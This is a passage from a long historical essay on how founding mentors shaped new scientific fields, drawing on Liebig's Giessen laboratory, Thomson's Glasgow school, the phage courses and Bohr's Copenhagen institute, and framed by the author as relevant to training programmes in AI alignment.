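# How founding mentors shape new scientific fields

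## What founding generations, research schools and scientific lineages are

Of some 130 people who took the first ten summer courses on bacteriophages at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, at least 30 became recognised researchers on these viruses or on bacterial genetics. The count comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), part of a memoir of Max Delbrück, the physicist turned biologist who organised the first course in 1945. Something similar happened in other young sciences, where the few people who took up a set of problems early trained a large share of the next generation because hardly anyone else could teach the subject. Historians, sociologists and economists have tried to work out how this affects what a field ends up studying, how fast it grows, and how much disagreement it can accommodate a generation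 later.

People building up AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, have a practical interest in how founding mentors shape a field. Their field is young, and many newcomers enter it through short programmes that pair them with an experienced researcher. The people who run these programmes have to decide whom to admit, which problems to assign and how fast to expand. The founders of older fields made the same decisions long enough ago that we can now see the results.

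### The terms

A founding generation is the first group of people who work mainly on a field's problems and train others to do the same. Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who worked on phage together at Cold Spring Harbor in the 1940s, were part of one. The term excludes people who publish an early result and then return to other work, as a chemist might.

A research school is smaller than a founding generation and is based in one place. Historians mostly use Gerald Geison's definition, which Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, already called canonical: "small groups of mature scientists pursuing a reasonably coherent programme of research", working alongside advanced students in the same institution and in constant direct contact with them. Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen is the usual example. Many real groups don't fit the definition well. Servos thought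 it debatable whether the physicist Hermann Helmholtz ever led a research school, and most of the historians whose essays he was introducing had to stretch or qualify the term.

A scientific lineage is a chain of mentors and trainees that leads back to one founder, and its members need not have worked in the same building. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, treat such chains as a network in which each scientist is a node, with an arrow from every mentor and an arrow to every student. The anatomist Giuseppe Levi heads one such chain. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) credits him with training three future Nobel laureates: Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini. Luria was also a founder of phage genetics, so where a lineage starts depends on the field whose history one is tracing.

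A specialty is a group of researchers who share problems and methods and know one another's work. It is smaller than a discipline; phage genetics around 1950 was a specialty within biology. Its members often keep in touch through what the historian of science Derek de Solla Price called an invisible college, an informal network across institutions whose members swap drafts and meet at the same conferences. Price put the limit at about a hundred people, because a scientist cannot follow the work of many more. A specialty can contain several research schools at once, and they may be rivals. Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of scientific revolutions, expected such rivalries to be rare and short in a mature science. Servos reports that later historians found schools that disagreed for decades about what counts as a proper question.

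Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by working with someone and find hard to write down. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, and the best-known example from the sociologist Harry Collins. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins followed seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Papers, preprints and internal reports on the laser were in circulation, but nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked at one.

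Part of the trouble was that the experts were unaware of what they knew. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. But some of the missing knowledge was easy to put into words, and people withheld it. One physicist told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you did the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. "Tacit" can therefore cover both knowledge that experts cannot articulate and knowledge that they keep back. Only the first strictly needs a mentor, though personal contact helps with both. In a later case, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blamed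 missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the twenty-year delay before Western physicists could repeat a Russian measurement.

### Agenda, growth and diversity

The agenda of a field is the set of problems, methods and standards of evidence that its members treat as central. One can trace it by listing dissertation topics, the materials people work with and the kinds of proof that journals accept, and checking whether these change after a founder arrives and whether people outside the founder's group make the same changes. Delbrück's "phage treaty" of 1944 is an unusually clear example of such a change. Until then, most researchers worked on strains they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. Delbrück got them to agree on seven phages and a single bacterial host.

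One can measure how fast a field grows by counting people, papers or attendance at meetings, but a field can double its membership and learn little. The first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people, and the later annual meetings drew hundreds. For individual mentors, *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) uses the records of 114,666 mathematicians to measure fecundity, the number of protégés a person trains over a career. An earlier sociologist, Diana Crane, had written that scientific knowledge grows along an S-shaped curve. Collins objected that researchers had shown this for the volume of scientific activity, not for knowledge.

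Intellectual diversity, the range of problems, methods and rival views that a field sustains, is the hardest of the three to observe. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* offers two measures for individuals: how far a trainee's topics move away from the mentor's, and how the trainee's circle of collaborators changes. Both are useful, but they can't establish whether a whole field is diverse, because a hundred students could each leave their mentor's topic for the same new one. Assessing a field also requires checking whether competing schools survive and whether people from outside the main lineage can get published and hired.

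Around 1900, scientists often used "school" as an insult. Henry Armstrong, an English chemist, complained that Wilhelm Ostwald's followers in physical chemistry treated unbelievers as heretics and controlled the main channels of publication. August Kekulé, who had started out as Liebig's pupil, told younger chemists to free themselves from "the spirit of the school" and was proud of belonging to none. Crane still used the word that way in 1972, for a group that accepts its leader's ideas uncritically and sets up its own journal to avoid outside referees. According to Servos, more recent historians have mostly stopped worrying about schools, because eminent scientists so often come from other eminent scientists' laboratories.

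That observation shows that close training can accompany original work, but not that the training caused it, and it leaves out any work the school crowded out elsewhere. Kekulé's advice also has some statistical support. In the records of tens of thousands of scientists since 1960, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* finds that having a strong mentor is associated with many kinds of success, and that protégés have the most impact when they break away from the mentor's topics.

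The three outcomes can conflict. The phage treaty presumably helped the field grow by making a newcomer's results meaningful to everyone else, but it did this by excluding other phages. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how well the founder chose the phages to study.

### What a mentor does

*Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) notes that research on mentoring usually starts from Kram's 1983 distinction between psychosocial support and career help. That distinction works for studying individual careers. To see how a mentor shapes a field, it helps to divide mentoring into four functions instead: teaching technique, choosing problems, recruiting and selecting people, and placing them in jobs.

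Teaching technique is the most obvious function. For example, Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, describes the phage courses as hands-on training for generations of researchers. Servos tentatively suggested that technique is a small part of what masters pass on, and that guidance about the structure of a discipline's problems matters more: where to look for questions, how to phrase them, and how much time to spend on each. He added that students also pick up enthusiasm and the will to persevere from example. He conceded that historians had not yet properly established what research schools teach, and that "tacit knowledge" could be a way of avoiding the question. If he is right about problem choice, mentors influence a field's agenda most through this guidance.

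Eminent scientists look for outstanding students, while ambitious students look for the leaders of their field. Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist who studied American Nobel laureates, called this "bilateral associative selection". *Social stratification in science* (2024) describes the later stages of her account. The master steers the student towards big and risky problems, early success brings privileged access to resources and new openings, and eventually the master becomes a sponsor. Laureates nominated their former students for the prize and lobbied for them, often strenuously. Ten laureates together trained 30 of the 71 American winners in Zuckerman's study.

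Such sponsorship belongs to the fourth function, along with introductions and recommendations. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* points out that the mentor benefits too, because successful trainees extend the mentor's own network and standing. Sponsorship also helps a research school spread beyond its original institution. That spread depends less on how many people the founder trains than on how many the founder places in university posts, where they can run laboratories and train students of their own.

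### Selecting and training

Zuckerman's figure of 30 laureates from ten masters has at least three possible explanations. The masters may have taught their students to do exceptional work, picked students who would have done it anyway, or promoted their students' claims to the prize committee. Elisabeth Crawford, a historian who worked in the Nobel archives, favoured a version of the third. She saw little to distinguish laureates from other leading scientists except a series of decisions made in Sweden. Students also chose their mentors. According to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most of the laureates Zuckerman interviewed had been quite selective about their mentor, and future laureates who worked together generally did so before either had won. These students could recognise a good laboratory before it was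 known for a prize, which is itself a sign of talent. *Neurotree*, an article on an online family tree of neuroscientists, adds that a mentor's skill is also hard to separate from institution, age and luck.

A little algebra shows the size of the problem. Suppose a student's later success is

$$y = bQ + cT + e,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the teachers, $T$ is the talent the student arrived with, and $e$ is everything else, unrelated to either. The interesting number is $b$, the effect of better teachers. If nobody can measure $T$, a comparison of students across departments gives

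$$b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}$$

instead. Talented students go to good departments, so the extra term is positive, and teaching gets the credit for admissions. More data of the same kind will not remove it.

Separating a teacher's influence from the students' own ability requires a change in teachers that has nothing to do with the students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the Nazi dismissal of professors as such a change. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years German universities had dismissed about 18 percent of their mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematics staff, while some departments lost nobody. Waldinger used records of everyone who took a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938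 to compare how students fared in departments with and without dismissals.

Teachers had a large effect on their students' careers. Waldinger measured the quality of a department's staff by their citations and found that a rise of one standard deviation increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, when the average former student had about 11. Selection was strong, because the best students routinely transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, but the effect was still large after Waldinger accounted for this selection.

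So selection cannot be the only explanation, at least in that setting. How far this applies to founding mentors is less clear. Waldinger's estimate concerns the average quality of a department in an old discipline with many other good teachers, while a founder may be the only teacher in a new field. The result separates selection from teaching, suggesting problems and helping students find posts, but it doesn't separate those three from one another, because all three stopped at once when a professor was dismissed.

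No such experiment exists for the phage courses. The first course had an admission test that required some calculus and ease with large numbers, and the memoir of Delbrück claims only that the courses must at least have confirmed an interest the students already had. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have gone into phage research anyway.

Founders shape a field partly by selecting who enters it. Requiring a calculus test for entry to a biology course changes who becomes a biologist, even if the course itself teaches them nothing. For a student deciding which laboratory to join, this selection makes mentors harder to judge because it inflates the reputation of famous ones.

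### Kinds of evidence

Case histories give the most detail on what a mentor did, but historians mostly write them about fields that succeeded. Statistical methods cover far more people but provide much less detail about each.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Archival case histories (Giessen, Copenhagen, the phage group, Yale) | What did this mentor do, and what did the students do next? |
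| Sociological comparison | What do groups that grew into specialties have in common? |
| Mathematical models of spread | How fast does a technique or idea pass from person to person? |
| Academic family trees | Do a few lineages dominate a field more than chance would produce? |
| Studies of leaders' deaths | Who enters a field, and with what ideas, once its leader has gone? |
| Studies of sudden expansions | What happens to training when newcomers outnumber the people who can teach them? |
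| Records of AI alignment's training programmes | Who mentors newcomers today, on what problems, and where do they go afterwards? |

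## Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen, 1824–1852

In May 1824 the Grand Duke of Hesse gave Justus Liebig, then 21, a post in chemistry at the small University of Giessen without consulting the professors, who resented it. The laboratory occupied part of an army barracks and had 100 florins for its first year's expenses, a third of Liebig's salary. In *The Chemist Breeders*, the starting point for most later historians of research schools, Morrell (1972) judged that by 1839 Giessen was the world's outstanding research school in chemistry. Because he began with so little, Giessen is a good case for studying what a founder can add to a field, and what Liebig owed to other people and to luck.

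### From pharmacy school to research laboratory

Liebig began by training pharmacists and tradesmen rather than researchers, at a private institute he ran with a few colleagues. Students' fees went straight to the teachers. ChemistryViews, an online chemistry magazine, dates the institute to 1827–1833, though others put its opening as early as 1825 and its full acceptance by the university as late as 1835. One member of the university senate objected that universities existed to train servants of the state, not soap-boilers and vinegar makers. Private mining and pharmacy schools already taught practical chemistry, as Times Higher Education's *Prussian animated by English sewage*, a review of William Brock's biography of Liebig, points out.

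By 1827 Liebig had decided that the usual course at such institutes left students unable to do a competent analysis. He held the lectures in the summer and had all the students work in the laboratory from morning to evening throughout the winter, with weekly examinations. The later Giessen course grew out of this arrangement.

Students began with qualitative analysis, identifying what prepared mixtures contained. Ascanio Sobrero, an Italian student quoted in the Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker's *Justus von Liebig* (2003), remembered about four months of these exercises, with increasingly difficult mixtures. Students then learned to make pure substances in good yield from raw materials, a stage Liebig strongly emphasized. Only after that could they begin their own research. A doctorate took one to three years.

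The assistants taught the beginners. Liebig recalled that the advanced students had no real instruction. He chose a problem for each of them himself, and every morning he heard what the student had done the day before and planned to do next, and either agreed or objected. Twice a week in winter he reviewed the main questions of the day, drawing mostly on his own and the students' work. The students learned the rest from one another. They stayed so late in the evening that the laboratory servant regularly complained he couldn't get them out to clean.

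Historians disagree about how much of this Liebig planned. He said that he had formed the ambition in Paris, where the chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had let him work in his laboratory, and Morrell accepts this. The historian Frederic Holmes, who studied the first fifteen years at Giessen closely, found no such deliberate strategy. On his account, Liebig worked out the research school as he went along. In the 1820s Liebig gave his few doctoral students side issues from his own work. After 1831 he could also use students to collect data. Between 1835 and 1837, when other duties kept him from the bench, he began dividing whole areas of research among the best of them. Six advanced students carried out a large study of fats in this way, and in 1840 Liebig wrote to his friend Friedrich Wöhler that with such help one could turn out the boldest discoveries as if in a factory.

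### The five glass bulbs

The method of analysis changed in 1831. To study an organic compound, a chemist needs to know how much carbon, hydrogen and oxygen it contains. Chemists already worked this out by burning a weighed sample and measuring the products, but the carbon dioxide was hard to measure. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the time, collected it over mercury in a bell jar, put a small vessel of caustic potash inside, waited for the potash to absorb the gas, and then weighed the potash. Only a handful of experts could get accurate results this way.

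Liebig replaced the jar and the mercury with the Kaliapparat, or potash apparatus, five small connected glass bulbs containing potash solution. An analysis went as follows:

1. Weigh the sample, mix it with copper oxide, which supplies the oxygen, and heat it in a glass tube.
2. Pass the gases through a second tube filled with calcium chloride, which absorbs the water.
3. Bubble what is left through the five bulbs, where the potash absorbs the carbon dioxide.
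4. Weigh the calcium chloride tube and the bulbs again.

If the sample weighed $m$, the tube gained $w$ and the bulbs gained $g$, then in modern atomic weights

$$\text{carbon} = \tfrac{12}{44}\,g, \qquad \text{hydrogen} = \tfrac{2}{18}\,w, \qquad \text{oxygen} = m - \text{carbon} - \text{hydrogen}.$$

A gram of grape sugar, for example, gives 0.60 grams of water and 1.47 grams of carbon dioxide, so it contains 0.40 grams of carbon, 0.07 of hydrogen and 0.53 of oxygen. The oxygen figure also includes any errors in the other two. The last formula works only for compounds without nitrogen, which remained hard to measure for years. Liebig called his own apparatus for measuring nitrogen unbearable, and two of his students, Will and Varrentrapp, found a reliable method in 1841.

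Liebig said that nothing about the Kaliapparat was new except its simplicity and reliability. In 1838 he boasted to Wöhler that Berzelius had needed eighteen months for about 21 analyses of organic acids, while Giessen had just done 72 in three months without a failure. That is roughly twenty times as fast, or about fifteen times using the Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker's figures for Berzelius. Both estimates probably overstate how much the apparatus itself sped up the work, because Liebig had many people in his laboratory and Berzelius may have been working alone.

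Still, the change mattered a great deal for teaching. Berzelius's method, like Collins's laser, depended heavily on tacit skill. The Kaliapparat removed much of the difficult handling, so a determined student could get a trustworthy result after some practice. Liebig published a guide to the method in 1837, and his assistants' manuals of analysis soon appeared in English.

A fast method of analysis is useful to many students only if they have plenty to analyse. Chemists had been isolating new substances from plants and animals for decades but knew almost nothing about their composition. Rocke (2023), in *Origins and Spread of the 'Giessen Model' in University Science*, adds two other developments from around 1830. The first was the discovery of isomers, compounds with the same composition but different properties. Liebig's silver fulminate is highly explosive and Wöhler's silver cyanate is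 not, though both contain the same elements in the same proportions. Chemists needed many more analyses to explain how the same atoms could make different substances. The second was the use of formulas as "paper tools", which let chemists work out what had happened in a reaction by rearranging symbols on paper. Students' analyses now helped chemists explain isomers and reactions, as well as recording the composition of individual substances.

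Rocke thinks this combination made organic chemistry uniquely suited to the new kind of teaching. That seems right, because a physicist with Liebig's energy would have struggled to find hundreds of problems that a novice could finish in a few months. Liebig also had little competition in Germany, where the more active chemistry professors were working on inorganic compounds when he arrived.

Liebig's laboratory eventually carried out about 400 analyses a year. In 1846, fifteen students published 32 papers in the *Annalen*, which Liebig edited. Morrell calls the laboratory a "knowledge factory" and thinks its most important feature was that students of ordinary ability could do competent work there and publish it.

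### How many came, and what drew them

The number of students registered with Liebig grew from about 10 in 1830 to 20 in 1836 and 65 in 1843, or roughly 12 percent a year in the first period and 18 percent in the second. The university as a whole shrank from about 500 students to 300 between 1830 and 1836, so his growing numbers did not reflect a general rise in enrollment at Giessen.

The historian of chemistry Christoph Meinel, quoted by ChemistryViews, estimates that the laboratory had about 700 students and 30 visiting scholars from 1835 onward. He counts 83 students from Great Britain, 38 from Switzerland, 27 from France, 16 from the United States and 13 from Russia. The Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker gives slightly higher figures, which include assistants and add up to 228 people from outside Germany, nearly a third of the laboratory.

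Liebig did very little to select his students. The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor would later have an admission test, but Liebig ignored even the university's rule that students needed a leaving certificate from a classical secondary school. Most of his students seem to have lacked one, and his colleagues accused him of lowering standards. This makes it harder to attribute Giessen's results to admitting only the most promising applicants. Selection may still have mattered, because people who crossed Europe to spend all day in a laboratory had largely selected themselves, and Liebig could choose whom to promote once they were there.

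The low price also helped. From 1839 a course of eight to nine months, six days a week, cost 78 florins, or about £6 14s. The Royal College of Chemistry in London charged £25 for tuition in 1845, excluding chemicals and apparatus. Liebig could charge so little because the government of Hesse had started to pay. For the first ten years he had met roughly half the laboratory's costs himself. He threatened to resign in 1833, and then used invitations from Antwerp and St Petersburg to get better terms. In 1839 the state built him a new laboratory and agreed to cover the expenses of up to fifteen students, while Liebig paid for any beyond that number.

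*Breeding Chemists in Giessen* (2003) examines the government's side. Hesse wanted to modernise its university and encouraged professors to set up private ventures, including similar attempts in physics and forestry. Training pharmacists suited its plans. Liebig negotiated forcefully, but the government already wanted something like what he was offering.

The Kaliapparat cannot have drawn so many students to Giessen by itself. Five years after Liebig published it, he had only 20 registered students, and the big increase came once the state was paying and the fee was low. The technique did allow him to make use of the students when they came.

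### The rival school in Glasgow

Thomas Thomson opened a teaching laboratory at the University of Glasgow in 1818, six years before Liebig reached Giessen. He was a well-known textbook writer and, like Liebig, wanted students to help with a programme too large for one person. He set out to show that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. His students determined the composition of more than a quarter of the salts he needed.

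Thomson published the results in 1825, and two years later Berzelius wrote that many of the experiments had been made at the writing desk. Thomson denied it, but other chemists confirmed that his figures were unreliable. He turned to analysing minerals, but better analysts had already done most of that work. By the winter of 1839 he had four laboratory students. He had sent his own son and nephew to Liebig, and a Liebig pupil eventually succeeded him in the Glasgow chair.

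Morrell used the two schools to work out what a laboratory of the time needed to flourish. The table lists his conditions and how far each man met them.

| Condition | Liebig at Giessen | Thomson at Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | Organic chemistry, new and uncrowded | Atomic weights, then minerals, against strong rivals |
| Leader's reputation | Rising with his ambitions | Badly damaged after 1827 |
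| Technique | Fast, reliable and easy to teach | Slow to develop and unreliable |
| Supply of students | International, many wanting careers in chemistry | Mostly local, many going into industry |
| Publication | His own journal; students published under their own names | No regular outlet after 1826; most student results appeared in his books |
| Power in the university | Colleagues gave way as his fame grew | Long hours lost to lecturing, examining and university politics |
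| Personal hold on students | Devotion, still strong decades later | Respect, but a brusque manner |
| Money | State support from 1835, much more from 1839 | Paid the running costs himself |

The list is persuasive but too neat. Morrell conceded that his model tends to idealise Liebig's success, so Thomson was bound to look bad by comparison. Comparing only two schools that differ in eight ways also cannot show which differences mattered. Thomson was also much older when he got a proper laboratory, at 58 to Liebig's 36.

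Glasgow spent about three times as much on Thomson's new building in 1831 as Hesse later spent on Liebig's, so good premises weren't enough for success. Credit for research may have mattered more than it first appears. Thomson acknowledged his students' analyses but mostly treated them as his own property, whereas a Giessen student could leave with papers to his name, which would have mattered to anyone hoping for a post elsewhere.

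### Who belonged to the school

Historians disagree about how many of Liebig's 700 students to count as members of his research school. Fruton (1990), in *Contrasts in Scientific Style*, listed a Liebig research group separately from the other pupils. Munday (1995), in *Sturm und Dung*, objected that Fruton and Morrell had both defined a research school too narrowly. By Munday's estimate, about a fifth of the students, or roughly 140, worked on problems in organic chemistry that Liebig suggested and directed. Many of the others went into industry and government and promoted his ideas there. Munday thinks they are just as important for explaining Liebig's influence, and that historians are being anachronistic when they measure them against the "research chemist".

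Liebig's 1840 book on agriculture is good evidence for Munday's view. In it, Liebig argued that plants live on inorganic substances such as water, carbon dioxide and ammonia, not on decayed matter in the soil. The book went through nine German editions and nineteen in other languages. Lyon Playfair, a former student, translated it into English and was among the first to test its principles in the field, using a factory-made fertiliser. Charles Gerhardt, another former student, translated it into French. *Jamaican Chemists in Early Global Communication* (2018) notes that most of Liebig's English translators had studied with him.

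But Munday's standard ought to apply to Glasgow as well, and it changes how we should judge Thomson's laboratory, which failed as a research school but did rather well as a training school for industry. Thomson complained that he lost promising pupils to manufacturing. Several of them ran dye works, alum works and other chemical plants, and Liebig credited Thomson and his pupil Thomas Graham with the growth of Glasgow's chemical industry.

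Fruton's narrower group is probably the better one to follow in studying chemistry as a research field. Most of Liebig's better students became teachers, according to Morrell, and a way of doing research can only reach a second generation through people who teach it. The wider group matters more for what farmers, manufacturers and governments came to expect of chemistry.

### The model spreads

Liebig worked hard to place his students. In 1845 he suggested three of his former assistants for the professorship at a new College of Chemistry in London, and even accepted the terms on behalf of one of them, August Wilhelm Hofmann. Hofmann ran the college much as Liebig ran Giessen. Meinel says that by 1865 Liebig's students held almost all the newly created chairs of chemistry in British universities, colleges and teaching hospitals. Among his other students, Eben Horsford became a professor at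 Harvard in 1847, partly on Liebig's recommendation, and Sobrero got a post in Turin through Liebig. Aleksandr Voskresensky went home to Russia, where Dmitri Mendeleev later called him the grandfather of Russian chemistry.

Hofmann's success suggests that a research school does not depend on a leader like Liebig, since the way of working evidently survived under a very different kind of person. In Chemistry World's *How two German chemists shaped chemistry education and research in Britain*, Meinel describes Hofmann as a diplomat who was good at preventing open conflict. Liebig was aggressive and published savage attacks on the state of chemistry in Prussia and Austria. However, Hofmann admired Liebig enormously, and thirty years later still compared him to a great general whose men loved him.

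Not all laboratory teaching that resembled Liebig's came from Giessen. Robert Bunsen was offering practical chemistry at nearby Marburg in the 1840s, with a semester's tuition and lodging for as little as £6 5s. Some sociologists, as Rocke recounts, explain the rise of German science by competition among the country's many universities, which had to bid for professors and students. Liebig's salary negotiations fit that explanation well. Germany would probably have developed mass laboratory teaching before long even if he had stayed in Paris.

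### Agenda, speed and diversity

The strongest argument for Liebig's influence is that he sped up the spread of research training in chemistry. He had ordinary students producing publishable results in large numbers within a few years of starting, and he sent out teachers who did the same elsewhere. Competition between universities might have spread this training anyway, but probably later.

Liebig's effect on the research agenda is harder to separate from the state of chemistry around 1830. Any chemist could have taken up the unanalysed compounds and the puzzle of isomers, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas was pursuing organic chemistry in Paris. Liebig's clearest contribution was to make combustion analysis a result that any competent chemist could be expected to supply. His influence on what others studied is easier to see after 1840, when he turned towards agriculture and physiology and several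 of his students built careers in related fields. Max Pettenkofer took up hygiene, Carl Schmidt the chemistry of metabolism, and Wilhelm Henneberg the feeding of farm animals.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. Life in the laboratory was narrow, and Morrell says Liebig did not allow his students to stray from advancing pure chemistry. August Kekulé, who later worked out the ring structure of benzene, turned down an assistantship with Liebig. The chemist Francis Japp thought that if Kekulé had accepted, he might have spent his life on research "cut to a single pattern". Kekulé went on to learn from Dumas, Gerhardt and Alexander Williamson, and Servos reports that he credited these later teachers with his freedom from any school.

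Yet two of the three people who helped Kekulé break away from Liebig's school, Gerhardt and Williamson, had studied at Giessen themselves, so the school was by then producing chemists different enough from Liebig, and from one another, to broaden a student's thinking. Kekulé is a single, exceptional case, and nobody recorded what became of the students who took the safe post and kept to the pattern. He also had alternatives to Liebig's school, since Dumas worked independently of Liebig in Paris, and Berzelius and his pupils went on disputing Liebig's theories in print. A student in a field with only one good laboratory could not have broken away as he did.

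## Bohr's institute in Copenhagen in the 1920s

Young quantum physicists in the 1920s had several good places to learn, and the ablest usually studied in more than one. Arnold Sommerfeld taught in Munich, Max Born in Göttingen and Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, describes a regular exchange of students among the three. Between 1925 and 1927, quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms and smaller particles behave, came largely out of that exchange.

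Bohr had made his name in 1913 with a model of the atom in which electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump from one to another. His Institute for Theoretical Physics opened in March 1921, in a city with almost no history as a centre of physics.

### Visitors instead of doctoral students

Sommerfeld's institute in Munich was a German-style research school. He took students through the doctorate, and about fifty of them went on to academic careers. The next step in Germany was to become a Privatdozent, an unsalaried lecturer who lived on students' fees while waiting for a professorship.

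Bohr trained very few doctoral students. A list in the Niels Bohr Archive names five dissertations from his institute, all between 1927 and 1936. Most of the young people around him were foreigners who already had doctorates. Kojevnikov (2013), in *The Copenhagen community*, treats this as a basic difference from the German schools. "Postdoctoral" is a convenient word for them, but the historian Ryan Dahn objects that hardly anyone used it at the time, in *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023), his Physics Today review of Kojevnikov's later book.

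In *Birthplace of a New Physics*, Robertson counts more than sixty physicists from 17 countries who came to work at the institute in its first decade. They included Oskar Klein from Sweden, Hendrik Kramers from the Netherlands, Yoshio Nishina from Japan, John Slater from the United States, Paul Dirac from Britain and George Gamow from the Soviet Union. Any count for the early years may be slightly off, because the institute began its guest book only in 1927, and a member recalled in an American Institute of Physics interview filling in the earlier years from memory. The numbers were small either way; Liebig had about as many students in 1843 alone.

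Aaserud points out in *Niels Bohr as fund raiser* that the visitors stayed for one or two years and had no prospect of a career in Denmark. Even Danes had trouble finding posts. In 1912 Bohr's brother Harald feared that a scientific post at the university might be impossible to get for many years, perhaps for ever, and two Danish students who sometimes assisted Bohr later left for the United States. So almost everyone who learned physics in Copenhagen later practised it elsewhere. In *Knabenphysik* ("boys' physics"), Kojevnikov is now following such travelling researchers into the 1930s, when they built up quantum mechanics in North America, the Soviet Union and India.

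Bohr's institute doesn't fit Geison's definition of a research school, because its visitors didn't all pursue one programme. They remembered being free to work on whatever problem in theoretical physics seemed most urgent. The institute was more like the meeting place of an invisible college. Kojevnikov estimates that the whole informal network included about two hundred graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, roughly twice Price's limit.

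### Who paid

Bohr needed money for the visitors as well as the building, and he was good at getting it. The Carlsberg Foundation, funded by the brewery's profits, had paid for his studies in Britain and later supported people at his institute. The Danish state had set up the Rask-Ørsted Foundation after the First World War to pay for international scientific work, using money from the sale of the Danish West Indies to the United States. Its planners argued that neutral countries could now have an influence out of proportion to their population.

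The third source was the International Education Board (IEB), an American body funded by Rockefeller money. Its head, Wickliffe Rose, wanted to make "the peaks higher" by sending the most promising young scientists to the best institutions. The IEB chose people and places by general quality and prestige and did not ask for a particular project. It agreed to pay for an expansion of Bohr's institute before Rose set out on his 1923 tour of European science. This was its first grant to a physics institution. The IEB spent most of its budget on buildings and equipment, but Aaserud regards the fellowships as the backbone of the programme. IEB fellows in Copenhagen included Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan from Germany, Samuel Goudsmit from the Netherlands, and Gamow.

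Kojevnikov thinks politics and inflation also did much to bring physicists to Copenhagen. Scientists from the former Allied countries were boycotting their German colleagues, and neutral Copenhagen was one of the few places where the two sides could meet. German inflation had meanwhile ruined the Privatdozent's already small income, so a fellowship abroad attracted even people who would once have stayed at home. In November 1922 Erwin Schrödinger congratulated Wolfgang Pauli on going to Bohr and said he dreaded having to return to Germany. The next summer Pauli had to choose between Hamburg and a second stay with Bohr, and told Sommerfeld he knew as little about his future as an electron knows where it will jump next. He went back to Hamburg and reported with relief that scientific life there was very lively, even though German physics was short of money.

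Neutrality can explain why physicists met in a neutral country, but not why they chose Denmark. The Netherlands had also stayed out of the war and had stronger physics to begin with. According to Kojevnikov, Sweden sought the same kind of influence through the Nobel prizes. *Copenhagen and Niels Bohr* (2022) credits both helpful Danish science policy and Bohr's skill as a fundraiser and leader, which seems about right.

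The IEB's policy also makes Bohr's teaching harder to judge than Liebig's, because Bohr's fellows had already trained at a university and a foundation had selected them as exceptional.

### Helpers, talk and drafts

Bohr thought by talking, so he would ask a visitor to become his "helper", which meant listening, objecting, and taking dictation. He often went through an exasperating number of drafts, according to Henk Kubbinga in Europhysics News (2008). Heisenberg remembered Bohr filling half a page with a few sentences and then crossing everything out. When a paper was nearly finished, Bohr would change it all again the next day, and he could spend half an hour deciding whether a verb should be indicative or subjunctive.

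This was useful to Bohr, who got a clever critic whose fellowship someone else paid for. The helper got to watch an eminent physicist decide what counted as a problem and which answers to reject. Servos thought masters mainly pass on this kind of guidance. Visitors who were not helping Bohr at the time worked on their own problems and joined the open discussions.

They also shared drafts and wrote to one another constantly, as Charles Day recounts in Physics Today's *Postdocs then and now* (2021), so a physicist in Copenhagen could hear of a result well before a journal printed it. This mattered a great deal after 1925. In a talk for the University of British Columbia's chemistry department, Kojevnikov counted more than 200 publications within eighteen months of Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, most of them by people under 30 without permanent posts. He says most of the informal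 exchange before publication took place in Copenhagen. His count covers the whole world, so we can't tell from it how much slower the work would have gone without Bohr's institute.

### Heisenberg's two stays

Heisenberg came to Copenhagen doubting Bohr's model of the atom. He had studied with Sommerfeld and worked with Born. In a letter of November 1922, he reported that the American John Van Vleck had calculated the model exactly and got 22 volts for the atom's ionisation, which experiments contradicted. He concluded that the model had to be wrong. Early in 1924 he told Bohr that he intended to qualify as a lecturer under Born but would be glad to spend a semester in Copenhagen. He went that autumn, took his turn as Bohr's helper, and worked with Kramers on how atoms scatter light.

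That work led towards quantum mechanics. In Bohr's model an electron in a given orbit moves periodically, and one can describe its position as a sum of oscillations whose frequencies are multiples of the orbit's own frequency. But the light that comes out of an atom has other frequencies, and each of them depends on two states:

$$\nu(n,m) = \frac{E_n - E_m}{h},$$

where $E_n$ and $E_m$ are the atom's energies before and after the jump and $h$ is Planck's constant. In their theory of scattering, Kramers and Heisenberg replaced quantities that belonged to one orbit with quantities that belonged to a pair of states.

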